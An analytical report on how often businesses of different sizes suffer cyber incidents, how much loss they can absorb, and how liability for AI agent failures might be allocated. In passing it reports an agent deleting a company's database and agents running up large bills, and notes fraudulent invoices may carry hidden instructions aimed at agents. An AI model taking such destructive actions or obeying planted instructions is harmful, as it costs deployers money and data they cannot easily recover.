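Small firms have the higher incident rate per dollar of revenue, though not per firm. A company with more than $100 billion in revenue takes in at least 10,000 times as much as one with less than $10 million, but it has only about 1,170 times as many recorded incidents. The smallest firms therefore have at least eight times as many per dollar of revenue. This means a given amount of business comes with more incidents when many small firms do it than when one very large firm does, but it doesn't raise any single small firm's risk.

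### The gap is narrowing

According to the Cyentia Institute's model, a typical firm's chance of a cyber incident in the following year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. Over that period, the chance more than doubled for smaller firms but fell for the very largest.

The study's summary and main text give different figures. According to the summary, the probability more than doubled for firms with under $1 billion in revenue and fell by 50% for those with over $100 billion. The main text puts the cut-off for the smaller firms at $100 million and the fall for the largest at a third. Both versions agree on the direction, so the trend is worth taking seriously, but neither figure for the fall is safe to quote alone.

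The gap between the top and bottom bands also narrowed in the comparison with all firms. Around 2009, a firm in the top band had about 15,000 times as many recorded incidents as one in the bottom band (3,600 ÷ 0.24). In the latest data, it had 1,170 times as many.

Insurers' figures are more mixed. Chubb (2026) reports that claims became significantly less frequent for US businesses of all sizes between 2020 and 2022, but 86% more frequent between 2024 and 2025 for firms in Europe and the UK with less than $100 million in revenue. Chubb suggests that criminals are increasingly targeting smaller firms. A one-year rise at a single insurer could also reflect a change in which firms bought its policies.

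Cyentia says its data can't explain the trend, but it offers some guesses. Criminals may have switched to attacking large numbers of easy targets, or small firms may have moved their work online faster than they learned to protect it, while large firms spent more on security. Better record-keeping could also have produced part of the trend. Cyentia attributes some of the early growth in total recorded incidents to breach-disclosure laws. If small firms' incidents are now more likely to be recorded than before, these firms would appear to be getting riskier even if their actual risk had not changed.

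### Weaker defences

Small firms could be worse at defending themselves and still have fewer incidents, if criminals attack them less. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, a paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tries to separate these two factors. The paper, which does not necessarily represent the office's views, compares firms' revenue with their scores from CyberCube, a company that models the cyber risk of thousands of firms.

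Exposure to attack rose with revenue in all eight sectors. A second score, which combined a firm's preparedness with its susceptibility to attack, followed a U shape in most sectors. Very small firms scored fairly well, firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million scored worst, and the largest scored best. The paper describes the worst-scoring firms, which it calls "mid-size", as having enough money to attract criminals but not enough for strong defences.

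Many others would call those firms small. Chubb classes every business with less than $100 million in revenue as small or medium-sized, and the European Commission's limit for a small firm is €10 million in turnover. A bakery with a few branches and $3 million in sales would be at or near the bottom of the U. Someone could cite this study as evidence that small businesses are the weakest or that they are relatively safe, depending on which firms they call small.

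According to the study, criminals target the very smallest firms less because their data would bring only a modest ransom, which makes these firms' defences appear relatively strong. Their good scores therefore don't show that their defences are good. The scores also come from a model, and nobody in this study checked them against actual break-ins. If the model assumes that tiny firms are unattractive targets, its scores can't provide independent evidence that they are.

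Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) compares how often organisations of different sizes stopped attacks already under way. The security company surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had experienced a ransomware attack in the past year. Among organisations with 100 to 250 employees, 34% stopped the attack before the criminals could encrypt data or extort them, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees.

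Sophos concludes that small businesses carry "a disproportionate share of the damage". The survey can't establish that on its own, because it covered only ransomware victims. It shows that the smaller organisations did worse once attacked, but not how many organisations of each size were not attacked. Its smallest size band also starts at 100 employees, which excludes about 97% of British businesses with staff, including every firm that DSIT calls micro or small.

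Still, a gap of twelve percentage points is substantial, and it narrows the difference between small and large firms. As a rough illustration, if 46% of small firms and 69% of large ones faced an attack, as in the UK survey, and 66% of the small firms attacked and 54% of the large ones failed to stop it, then about 30% of small firms and 37% of large ones would suffer a successful attack. The difference would shrink from 23 points to about 7. Only the direction of this change is informative, because ransomware is far rarer than these figures imply and the size bands don't match.

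### The 81% figure

The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that supports victims of identity crime, found in its *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) that 81% of small businesses had suffered a security breach, a data breach or both in the past year. This is nearly twice the UK survey's figure for micro businesses, even though the UK figure includes attacks that did no harm.

The number comes from an online questionnaire completed in August 2025 by 662 people whom SurveyMonkey selected. All were owners or executives of firms with up to 500 employees, including solo workers and gig workers. They were concentrated in finance, technology, manufacturing and retail. The center's announcement doesn't mention weighting the results to match the country's mix of small businesses.

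Other answers suggest that the respondents weren't typical. Among the small businesses that reported a breach, 62.5% put the total cost above $250,000, which is hard to believe of a representative group that includes gig workers. Perhaps the sample contained many firms close to the 500-employee limit, or people who had suffered an incident were more willing to finish the questionnaire. Respondents also listed AI-powered attacks as a root cause of more than 40% of the incidents, but few small-business owners could tell whether a criminal had used AI.

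Even if the 81% were accurate, it couldn't show that small businesses suffer incidents more often than large ones, because the center didn't survey any large ones. Nor can it be compared directly with the UK's 69% for large businesses, since the surveys covered different countries, asked different questions and chose respondents differently. The UK survey is a much better guide to the chance that an ordinary small firm has an incident. Its figures are official statistics based on a sample meant to represent the country's businesses, and firms of every size answer the same questions.

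### Incidents missing from the data

The UK survey includes only incidents that firms noticed and were willing to report, and large firms have more people looking for them. According to DSIT, 76% of large businesses have a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of micro businesses. If micro businesses with an incident were only about 60% as likely as large ones to notice and report it (42 ÷ 69), the true rates would be equal. That seems plausible, so the survey's broadest measure is only weak evidence that large firms have more incidents.

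The evidence is better for cyber crime. Underreporting could explain the whole gap only if micro businesses were just 35% as likely to notice and report a crime (17 ÷ 48). Detection matters least for ransomware, because the criminals have to announce themselves to get paid.

Disclosure rules skew databases compiled from public sources toward large companies. A listed company may have to describe a serious incident in a public filing, and a large leak of customer data often leads to a lawsuit. If a bakery loses its customer list, probably only the bakery and a few customers hear of it. The Cyentia Institute attributes the public sector's high incident rate partly to stricter disclosure requirements, and the same reasoning applies to large companies. News coverage is even more skewed. When Cyentia looked at 2024 incidents gathered from media reports, the median loss was $28.5 million, compared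 with $950,000 in its main data for that year.

Underreporting would have to be enormous to explain the whole ratio of 1,170. It could more easily explain the ratio of 14 between firms under $10 million and those between $100 million and $1 billion. The smaller firms' incidents would need to be one-fourteenth as likely as the larger firms' to become public, which is possible if most of them are minor.

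Insurance claims don't depend on publicity, but they come only from firms with insurance. In the UK, 47% of businesses have some form of cyber cover. An insurer may turn away applicants with poor security, and Coalition sends its customers security alerts, so Coalition's small policyholders may be better protected than small firms in general. The fivefold gap would then be larger than the real one. But a big company may absorb minor losses without claiming, which would make the measured gap too small.

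These flaws differ enough that they are unlikely to have produced the same ranking by accident. The sources do all miss incidents that a firm never noticed, since it couldn't report, publicise or claim for them. The claim that small businesses are the most exposed therefore looks wrong if "exposed" means likely to have an incident, though the true gap between a small firm and an ordinary large one could be modest. How much an incident harms a firm is a separate question, and depends on how much the firm can afford to lose.

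### Individuals

None of these figures cover private individuals. Verizon deliberately excludes incidents that affect only individuals, giving the example of a friend whose laptop gets ransomware while downloading a game cheat.

*Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, estimated that about 9% of US residents aged 16 or older had experienced identity theft in the previous twelve months. The most common form was misuse of an existing credit card (almost 4%), followed by misuse of a bank account (3%) and of an email or social media account (2%).

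The Office for National Statistics estimated that individuals in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million incidents of fraud and 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, in the year to June 2026. About 49 million people there are aged 16 or over, so at most 9% were victims of fraud and at most 1.7% were victims of computer misuse. The real percentages will be lower because some people were victims more than once.

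Businesses report more fraud than this. The Office for National Statistics cites a 2024 Home Office survey in which 27% of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the past year. But a business has more people to deceive. If each of five employees had an independent 9% chance of becoming a victim, there would be a 38% chance of at least one fraud. Individuals therefore seem less likely than businesses to be victims, but they aren't clearly safer per person.

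### From cyber incidents to agents

The same arithmetic about shares applies to AI agents. If the company that sells the bakery its agent announces that 95% of incidents happened to small customers, readers can't tell whether small customers face a higher risk unless they know what percentage of the company's customers are small.

Large deployers will probably also have a higher rate of agent incidents per firm, because they run more agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. A bakery with one agent then has a 1% chance, while a company with 200 agents has an 87% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), if the incidents are independent. Identical agents may well fail together, which would lower the 87%. Either way, the company looks far more exposed than the bakery, even though its agents are just as safe. To decide how cautiously to set up an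 agent, we'd want the rate per agent or per task, and none of the sources measures anything like it.

Some of the business figures describe crimes that agents will encounter directly. In the Home Office survey that the Office for National Statistics cites, 11% of businesses had experienced fake-invoice fraud, and 7% had experienced mandate fraud, in which a criminal diverts payments by getting a business to change a supplier's bank details. An agent that pays the bakery's invoices will receive the same fraudulent messages as the owner did, and possibly versions with hidden instructions written for agents. These percentages indicate roughly how often criminals already target businesses with such fraud, but not whether an agent would fall for it more often than an owner would.

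The figures are a poor guide to mistakes that agents make without an attacker. Large firms have more incidents partly because they are worth attacking, but PocketOS's agent deleted the database without any attack. A firm's wealth doesn't make its agent more likely to misread an instruction. The gap between small and large firms could therefore be smaller for these errors than for cyber crime, or could even reverse if small firms give their agents broader access.

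The difference Sophos found in stopping attacks may not fully carry over to agent incidents either. An enterprise's security staff can interrupt a ransomware attack while the criminals are still working their way through the network. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for any security team to react. Extra staff would help more with slow damage, such as an agent that files invoices under the wrong supplier for months. Such errors are harder to notice than ransomware, so surveys of agent incidents will probably miss more of what happens in small firms than cyber surveys do.

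These percentages shouldn't be applied to agents. The 42% of micro businesses that had a breach or attack mostly received phishing messages. Any firm with an email address can get those, but a firm can be harmed by its own agent only if it deploys one. DSIT found in late 2025 that 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI of any kind. Of those businesses, 24% had any cyber-security practices in place to manage the risks.

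## How much loss each kind of user can absorb

The harm an incident does depends on its cost and on how much cash or savings the victim has at the time. A loss of $38,000 is about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $300 million a year, and two weeks' revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million. Large firms have more cyber incidents, but small firms have much less money to cover them.

### What insured incidents cost

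Verizon's Breach Impact Study has the most detailed figures by firm size. It covers roughly 70,000 insurance claims, 38,181 of them with recorded losses, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Verizon estimated the total loss by adding the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays) to what the insurer had paid or set aside to pay.

The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with less than $25 million in revenue, about $96,000 for firms with $25 million to $250 million, and about $283,000 for larger firms. In the worst 2.5% of claims, the largest firms lost more than $22 million, 22 times as much as the smallest group.

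Relative to revenue, though, small firms lose more than larger ones. Small firms' losses reached 3% of revenue in the worst tenth of claims and more than 7% in the worst 2.5%. For larger firms, the worst 2.5% came to no more than 2% of revenue. Verizon also describes small firms' losses as "up to 7%" of revenue, but 7% is roughly where the worst 2.5% of claims begin, not the maximum.

Verizon calls its figures a floor because they exclude uninsured costs such as a damaged reputation. That holds for any single incident but not necessarily for the median, which may well be below $38,000 because the study also leaves out claims where the loss was smaller than the deductible.

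Many of the small firms in the data are also bigger than a neighbourhood bakery. Half of their claims were above $38,000, but only about a tenth exceeded 3% of revenue. If both figures describe the same claims, at least 40% of the claims were above $38,000 but below 3% of revenue, so they must have come from firms with more than about $1.27 million in revenue.

Average losses look more alarming than median losses. Verizon doesn't publish its average, which it says would be in the millions, because a few enormous losses pull it far above what most victims lose. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites a survey commissioned by the Public Private Strategies Institute, in which small businesses lost an average of nearly $60,000 to payment fraud and more than $90,000 to email compromise. According to the same survey, fraud, scams or ransomware hit 72% of small businesses and cost them $131 billion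 in total. The United States has about 36 million small businesses, so that total works out to about $5,000 per victim. Either most victims lost far less than the averages suggest, or the total covers only some of the country's small businesses.

### Losses larger than a year's revenue

The Cyentia Institute, whose data come from public records, found much larger losses. In 2024, the worst 5% of incidents each cost the victim more than 117% of its annual revenue. The median was 0.65% of revenue, up from 0.08% in 2008. For firms with less than $100 million in revenue, the median loss over the past decade was $357,000. That is more than nine times Verizon's figure for small firms, although Cyentia's figure covers a wider range of firm sizes.

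The two studies probably disagree because they include different incidents. Verizon's claims cover some very minor ones, with response costs as low as $82. Most incidents in Cyentia's database have no recorded loss, and the recorded losses tend to come from sources such as class-action lawsuits and company filings, where expensive incidents are more likely to appear.

Suppose, for example, that five out of 1,000 incidents each cost more than a year's revenue. If all five become public but only a tenth of the other 995 do, the public record will contain about 105 losses. Those five will make up almost 5% of the recorded losses, although they were only 0.5% of the incidents.

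Limits on insurance payouts can't explain much of the gap. They could make Verizon's losses look too small, but only about 0.7% of claims reached the limit. Insurers may also turn away the riskiest firms, which would keep some of the worst losses out of the data.

Verizon's figures are the better guide to a small firm's loss from an ordinary incident. Cyentia's figures show that a loss can exceed a year's revenue, but they don't establish that one victim in twenty should expect such a loss. Losses that large seem most likely where a company with modest revenue holds a lot of other people's data. National Public Data filed for bankruptcy after criminals stole records linked to 270 million people, according to ITPro's *The National Public Data breach exposed 270 million users*. An agent with access to such a database could do damage that is very large relative to its deployer's revenue.

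### How long a small firm's cash lasts

A firm's cash reserves are a better measure than its revenue of what it can afford to lose, because most revenue is already committed to wages, rent and suppliers. JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) measures these reserves in "cash buffer days", the number of days a firm could keep up its average spending if no money came in. The median in 2025 was 17.6 days among 2.1 million American small businesses with accounts at the bank.

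An older figure of 27 days, which is still cited, comes from the bank's study of nearly 600,000 small businesses in 2015, summarised by the SME Finance Forum. The two samples differ, so the drop doesn't prove that small firms have become poorer, but 17.6 days is the better current figure.

Suppose an American bakery spends $1 million a year, or about $2,740 a day. If it has enough cash to cover 27 days of spending, about $74,000, a $38,000 loss would take about half of it. If it has enough for only 17.6 days, about $48,000, the same loss would take 79% and leave enough for less than four days if sales stopped.

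If the bakery's revenue is also about $1 million, the loss is 3.8% of revenue, which falls in the worst tenth of Verizon's small-firm claims. Such rare, large losses matter most for a firm's survival. The median firm's 17.6 days of cash equals 4.8% of its annual revenue if it spends roughly what it earns. A loss of 3% of revenue would take 62% of that cash, and a loss of 7% would exceed it by nearly half.

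Most small businesses are much smaller than this bakery. Median revenue in JPMorganChase's sample was $125,200, which implies about $6,000 in cash. One agent mentioned earlier spent $4,200 in three hours, which is 70% of that cash. Another agent's $47,000 weekend bill would nearly empty the bakery's account and is almost eight times what the median firm holds.

An agent can also cause a loss by stopping sales, as PocketOS's agent might have done if the database had stayed missing. In Verizon's data, only about 10% of claims included losses from interrupted business, but these had a median of about $90,000, the highest of any type of loss. An interruption also reduces the income the firm would use to recover. If the bakery's ordering system is down for ten days and no money comes in, the bakery uses up ten of its 17.6 days before it pays anyone to fix the system.

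Besides the firm's cash, the owner may have a credit line or personal savings, and suppliers may agree to wait for payment. JPMorganChase notes that firms in trouble often cut spending, which makes the cash last longer. The firms may also keep money at other banks. But a loan takes time to arrange, and a bank may be reluctant to lend to a business that has just lost its accounts.

For companies with more than $250 million in annual revenue, the median loss is $283,000, or at most ten hours' revenue. An ordinary incident is therefore unlikely to leave an enterprise short of cash.

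### What households have in reserve

Individuals have less money than most firms, but not necessarily less in reserve relative to what they spend. The US central bank surveyed nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed survey*, and Financer's *Emergency Fund Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of them had enough emergency savings to cover three months of spending. That is about five times the median small firm's buffer. The comparison is rough because people described their own savings, while JPMorganChase measured firms' account balances.

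The other 45% are in a weaker position. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that 63% of adults would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, down from 68% in 2021. The question is about how people would pay, so the remaining 37% includes some who have savings but would keep them for rent and put the expense on a credit card. Still, an agent that booked the wrong non-refundable flight could easily cost somebody $400.

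An employee who loses money through a personal agent will normally still receive their wages, but an incident that closes the bakery also stops its owner's income. If the owner has lent the business their savings or guaranteed its debts, the same incident can use up both the firm's reserve and the household's. Someone who works alone may have only one reserve for both business and household expenses.

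### Why the same risk costs a small firm more

The same chance of losing the same amount is worse for the party with less money. Economists explain this by *diminishing marginal utility*, the idea that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a simple model of this, in which a person's utility (roughly, well-being) is the logarithm of their wealth. In this model, losing half of one's money is equally bad for someone with $10,000 and someone with $10 million.

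Suppose the bakery's owner has wealth W and a 1% chance of losing $38,000 this year. The expected loss is $380 (0.01 × $38,000). The most the owner would pay to get rid of the risk is the amount P that leaves them equally well off either way:

ln(W − P) = 0.99 × ln(W) + 0.01 × ln(W − 38,000)

Solving for P gives:

P = W × [1 − (1 − 38,000/W)^0.01]

| Wealth | Most they would pay to avoid the risk | Excess over the expected loss |
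|---|---|---|
| $48,219 (17.6 days of the bakery's cash) | $742 | 95% |
| $74,000 (27 days of the bakery's cash) | $531 | 40% |
| $400,000 (the bakery's cash plus the owner's house and savings) | $399 | 5% |
| $100 million | $380.07 | 0.02% |

The owner, with $48,219, would pay nearly twice the expected loss to avoid the risk, while someone with $100 million would pay almost exactly the expected loss. If the richer party took over the risk for $500, both would be better off, even though the chance of an incident would be the same.

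Even if large companies have incidents more often, a small firm can still expect to lose a larger share of its money. Suppose a company with $100 million is five times as likely as the bakery to have an incident and loses $283,000 each time. Its expected loss is $14,150 a year, or 0.014% of its $100 million. The bakery's expected loss of $380 is 0.8% of its cash.

The third row of the table gives the best objection to this argument. If the owner can draw on a house and savings worth several hundred thousand dollars, the risk costs them only $19 more than the expected loss, and the case for moving the risk to somebody richer is weak. Which row applies depends on how quickly the owner can get that money. A house doesn't help with this week's wages unless a bank will lend against it before they are due. For someone who rents and has put all their savings into the business, the first row is closer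 to their situation.

The formula also gives extreme answers when the loss approaches everything the owner has. An owner with $40,000 would pay about $1,180 to avoid the risk, but the formula implies that an owner with $38,000 or less would give up practically everything to avoid a 1% chance of ruin, which real people don't do. Bankruptcy and limited liability can stop an owner's losses before that point, and lenders, suppliers and anyone the firm has harmed then bear whatever the owner can't pay.

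### Whether 60% of small firms close after an attack

No known study supports the common claim that 60% of small firms close within six months of a cyber-attack. Nextgov's *How a Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017) found that its most likely origin was a September 2011 Business Insider article by Ramon Ray, which gave no source. Ray told Nextgov that the figure probably came from an expert interviewed for the article, but he couldn't remember the expert's name.

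A month after that article appeared, the National Cyber Security Alliance, an American non-profit, linked to it in a press release. One of the alliance's infographics later credited the figure to the antivirus company Symantec, which said the figure wasn't based on its research. By 2017, the claim was in bills in both houses of Congress and in testimony from a federal trade commissioner and a senior official at the government's standards agency. When Nextgov pointed out the error, a congressional staff member said the number was not "hugely important" to the purpose of the House bill.

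The National Cybersecurity Alliance says in its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic* that it didn't produce the 60% figure, can't verify its source and doesn't recommend using it. Nextgov's *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress* (2017) reports that the chairman of the House Small Business Committee repeated the claim at a hearing two months after the first exposé. IT providers still had it on their home pages in 2026, according to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026).

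A quick calculation should have raised doubts about the 60% claim. In DSIT's survey, 42% of the UK's micro businesses had a breach or attack in a year. If 60% of those had closed, attacks would have shut down about a quarter of all micro businesses in a year. The claim may be meant to cover only serious attacks, but it doesn't specify which attacks count.

The security researcher Adrian Sanabria has tried to count actual closures. Sanabria's list, "Destroyed by Breach", had 26 businesses when BSides Knoxville (2026), a security conference, published its speaker notes. Whittaker (2026), in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*, reports that Sanabria put the total at a few dozen in an August talk. Rankiteo's *Knights of Old*, a summary of the talk that appears to be machine-written, gives 35 closures worldwide since 2001, mostly of firms with fewer than ten employees.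 Verizon recorded more than 7,000 breaches at small organisations in a single year. If 60% of those had led to closures, there would have been about 4,300.

Thirty-five is surely too low, however, because a closure is listed only if someone hears about it and connects it to the breach, and small firms' incidents rarely become public. The true number could be many times higher and still be far below 60%.

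Surveys haven't settled how often small firms close after a breach. Stahie (2019), in *Data Breaches Force 10% of Small Company Victims Out of Business*, reports a poll for the same alliance in which 10% of the small firms that suffered a breach went out of business and 25% filed for bankruptcy. But the respondents made security decisions at small businesses, and someone whose firm had closed would normally no longer be in that group, so it is unclear whom the 10% describes. BetaNews' *1 in 5 SMBs could be put out of business* cites research by the security company VikingCloud, in which nearly one in five small and medium-sized businesses would have to close after a successful attack. That figure is a forecast, not a count of firms that closed.

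Sources disagree about how often cyber incidents close businesses. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Breaches Are Increasing Business Insolvency Risks* (2025) says that breaches and ransomware are in many cases pushing American companies into bankruptcy or out of business. O'Flaherty (2023), in *Closed for Business*, calls such closures rare and notes that the breach is often only one of several causes. To separate those causes, a researcher would have to follow similar small firms with and without an incident and compare how many closed, since many close every year anyway.

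Knights of Old, a British haulage company with 750 employees, shows how the causes can combine. According to Rankiteo's summary, the company was already in financial difficulty when ransomware hit, and it couldn't recover its accounting files. Its £1 million cyber insurance policy paid out eight months too late, and the company shut down in 2023.

Few firms are known to close after an incident, even though the median firm has only 17.6 days of cash, partly because most incidents cost little or nothing. Owners also keep firms open by borrowing, putting in their savings or going without pay. Counts of closures therefore miss some serious losses, such as a $38,000 loan that an owner spends five years repaying.

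## Economic principles for deciding who should bear a loss

The company that sells an agent can often absorb a loss more easily than the small firm that uses it, which is one reason to make the seller pay. But whoever pays for a loss also has a reason to prevent it, and the party with the most money isn't always the one that can prevent it cheaply. Economists and lawyers have studied this conflict since about 1960, mostly with car crashes, railways and defective products in mind.

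In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly try to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. A precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents increases that sum. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), the judge Richard Posner criticised much else in the book but thought this a useful starting point.

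### The least-cost avoider

Calabresi's best-known proposal is to put the loss on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Invented figures, used throughout the rest of this section, show how the least-cost avoider can change with the deployer's size.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing badly in a year, and a precaution, such as having a person confirm each new payee, cuts that to 0.2%. Suppose also that a failure costs an individual $2,000, a small firm $500,000 and an enterprise $50 million. The reduction of 0.8 percentage points saves the individual an average of $16 a year, the small firm $4,000 and the enterprise $400,000.

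The developer can supply the precaution for $2 a user. The confirmations also cause friction (lost time and delay), which costs the individual $5 a year, the small firm $500 and the enterprise $100,000. A user could instead build its own version for a fixed $20,000 a year, designed around its own systems so that it adds no further friction.

| | Individual | Small firm | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
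| Loss if the agent fails | $2,000 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Average yearly saving from the precaution | $16 | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost if the developer supplies it, including friction | $7 | $502 | $100,002 |
| Cost if the user builds it | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Least-cost avoider | Developer | Developer | Enterprise |

The individual and the small firm would lose money by building the precaution themselves, but they gain from the developer's version. The enterprise gains from either version, but about $80,000 more from its own. This is because the standard precaution causes the enterprise friction, not because it is wealthier. If that friction were less than $19,998, the developer would be the least-cost avoider for all three.

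In practice, nobody has such neat figures. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggested that if we don't know whether an activity is worth its costs, the party best placed to weigh them should bear them. They also suggested that if we don't know who could avoid a loss most cheaply, it should fall on the party that, if we chose wrongly, could most easily make a deal with the cheapest avoider to prevent it.

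Both suggestions favour starting with the developer when deployers are small. A developer can see failures across all its customers, while a bakery may see one in its lifetime. A wrong choice is also easier to correct if the developer bears the loss first, because it can change its price list to give every customer a discount for taking more care. If the loss wrongly falls on 100,000 bakeries, each of them has to approach the developer. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) compared their test for liability to the reasoning of another scholar, who wanted hospitals and blood banks to pay when patients caught hepatitis from transfusions. A bakery's owner is in a similar position to those patients, because the owner can't inspect a language model any more than a patient can inspect the blood.

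A dollar calculation also treats every dollar as equally important, no matter who loses it. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledged that what counts as efficient depends on the existing distribution of wealth, and that a society may choose rules for their effect on that distribution as well as for efficiency.

### Why the parties don't simply bargain

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties could reach the efficient result whoever the law made responsible. In this example, the small firm would end up with the precaution either way. If the firm bears its own loss, the precaution would save it $4,000 and cost it $500 in friction, so it would be willing to pay the developer more than the $2 that the precaution costs to supply. If the developer has to refund the loss, the developer would save $4,000 by spending $2, and could afford to pay the firm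 $500 or more to put up with the friction.

The enterprise also builds its own control whether or not the developer is liable for its losses. A liable developer would rather give the enterprise $20,000 to build the control than pay $100,000 to compensate it for friction. The law therefore changes how much money each party ends up with, but not which precaution they use.

Coase didn't expect real bargaining to be free, and *Coase excerpts from Problem of Social Cost* notes in its introduction that free bargaining is rare. Calabresi and Melamed add that the argument also requires perfect knowledge. If negotiating a contract costs $4,000 in managers' and lawyers' time, the individual won't do it for a net gain of $9 ($16 − $7), and the small firm won't do it for $3,498 ($4,000 − $502). The enterprise might, because replacing the standard precaution with its own is worth about $80,000.

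Developers offer most customers a standard-form contract, a single set of terms to accept or refuse. An individual or small firm bears whatever losses those terms and the law leave with it. An enterprise can negotiate different terms if the law puts a loss on the wrong party, so the choice of legal rule matters most for small deployers. It would matter as much to them even if they were rich, as long as each had too little at stake to justify negotiating.

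Competition might improve standard terms without any bargaining, but only if customers can judge the risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why with the example of food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty restaurant loses customers, so restaurants keep their kitchens clean even if they never pay compensation. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more, and kitchens stay dirty. If diners also misjudge the average, they eat out too much or too little.

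At best, a bakery choosing an agent knows the average risk across agents, but not the risk of each one. An agent with a 1% yearly chance of failure would have a more than 99.9% chance of getting through a one-month trial without failing, so the owner would learn almost nothing from the trial. A developer with a safer agent could promise to refund losses, and would pay out less than a careless competitor making the same promise. Shavell notes in a footnote that customers who realise they can't judge a risk may insist on a guarantee.

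### The Hand formula

Once we know who could act, we must decide how much care to expect of them. The usual test comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944, it was loaded with flour when it broke loose from a pier in New York because a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster had failed to secure it properly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody knew it was leaking and it sank.

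Judge Learned Hand gave the test in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of a US federal appeals court. Call the probability of an accident P, the resulting injury L and the burden of adequate precautions B. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Hand applied the test to the victim, the barge's owner. The owner was fully compensated for the collision damage but bore a third of the damage from the sinking, because an attendant on board would have raised the alarm. By the same logic, a firm that leaves its agent unattended all weekend might lose part of its claim. But Hand also accepted that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Similarly, requiring an owner to approve everything an agent does would make the agent nearly useless.

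Economists usually compare the burden of a precaution with the loss it prevents, rather than with the whole expected loss. The small firm's expected loss is $5,000 a year (1% × $500,000), but the precaution prevents only $4,000 of it. If the precaution cost $4,500 a year, applying the formula to the whole expected loss would justify it, even though it would cost $500 more than it saves.

On the correct reading, a developer is negligent if it doesn't offer the small firm the precaution, since $502 is less than $4,000. But it would also be negligent toward the enterprise, since $100,002 is less than $400,000, even though the enterprise can protect itself for a fifth of the cost. The formula assesses one party's behaviour at a time, so it can't determine which of two parties should act. If both act to be safe, one has probably wasted its money.

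The formula also leaves out the cost of bearing a risk, an omission that Markovits analyses in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*. In Bernoulli's logarithmic model, a small firm's owner with total wealth of $600,000 would pay up to about $8,450 a year for the precaution, more than twice the $4,000 that the formula includes. The formula as ordinarily used therefore requires too little care to protect people who could lose most of what they own.

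### Using an agent carefully and using it too much

A party can reduce harm by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. Shavell's 1980 article shows that two common liability rules affect these choices differently. Under *negligence*, a party pays only if it took too little care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

In Shavell's driving example, a careful driver owes nothing under negligence even after hitting a pedestrian, and so has no financial reason to consider the extra accidents that extra miles cause. Under strict liability, the driver pays for those accidents and will skip a trip that isn't worth the risk to others.

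Suppose the $500,000 loss would fall on the small firm's suppliers and customers instead of on the firm. Even with the precaution, they lose an average of $1,000 a year (0.2% × $500,000). If the firm gains $600 a year from the agent, the group as a whole would be $400 a year better off without it. Under negligence, the firm keeps using the agent because it has taken proper care and owes nothing. Under strict liability, it stops, or uses the agent only for the jobs where it is most useful.

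Strict liability has the opposite weakness when victims can affect how often accidents happen. Pedestrians who know that drivers will always compensate them have less financial reason to limit how much they walk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

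If the developer pays for all losses, the deployer has little reason to keep the agent away from risky jobs, and if the deployer pays, the developer has little reason to turn away customers whose jobs are too risky. Charging per task helps because the developer can include the average loss in the price. But a flat price is the same whether the agent is making a $20 payment or a $200,000 one.

Courts in the United States generally reserve strict liability for activities that are dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require the activity to be uncommon. On that view, the use of AI agents shouldn't be exempt from strict liability merely because it has become common.

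### Deployers who can't pay

Liability encourages care only up to the amount that a party can lose. A party is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, for whom a $100,000 liability is no worse than a $30,000 one.

Suppose another small firm has $300,000 in assets and an agent that could cause $2 million of harm to third parties by leaking customers' records. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.2% saves society an average of $16,000 a year (0.8% × $2 million). But the firm can't lose more than $300,000, so it saves only $2,400. If the precaution costs $5,000 a year, the firm won't buy it, even though it would leave society $11,000 a year better off. The precaution would pay for itself only for a firm with at least $625,000 in assets.

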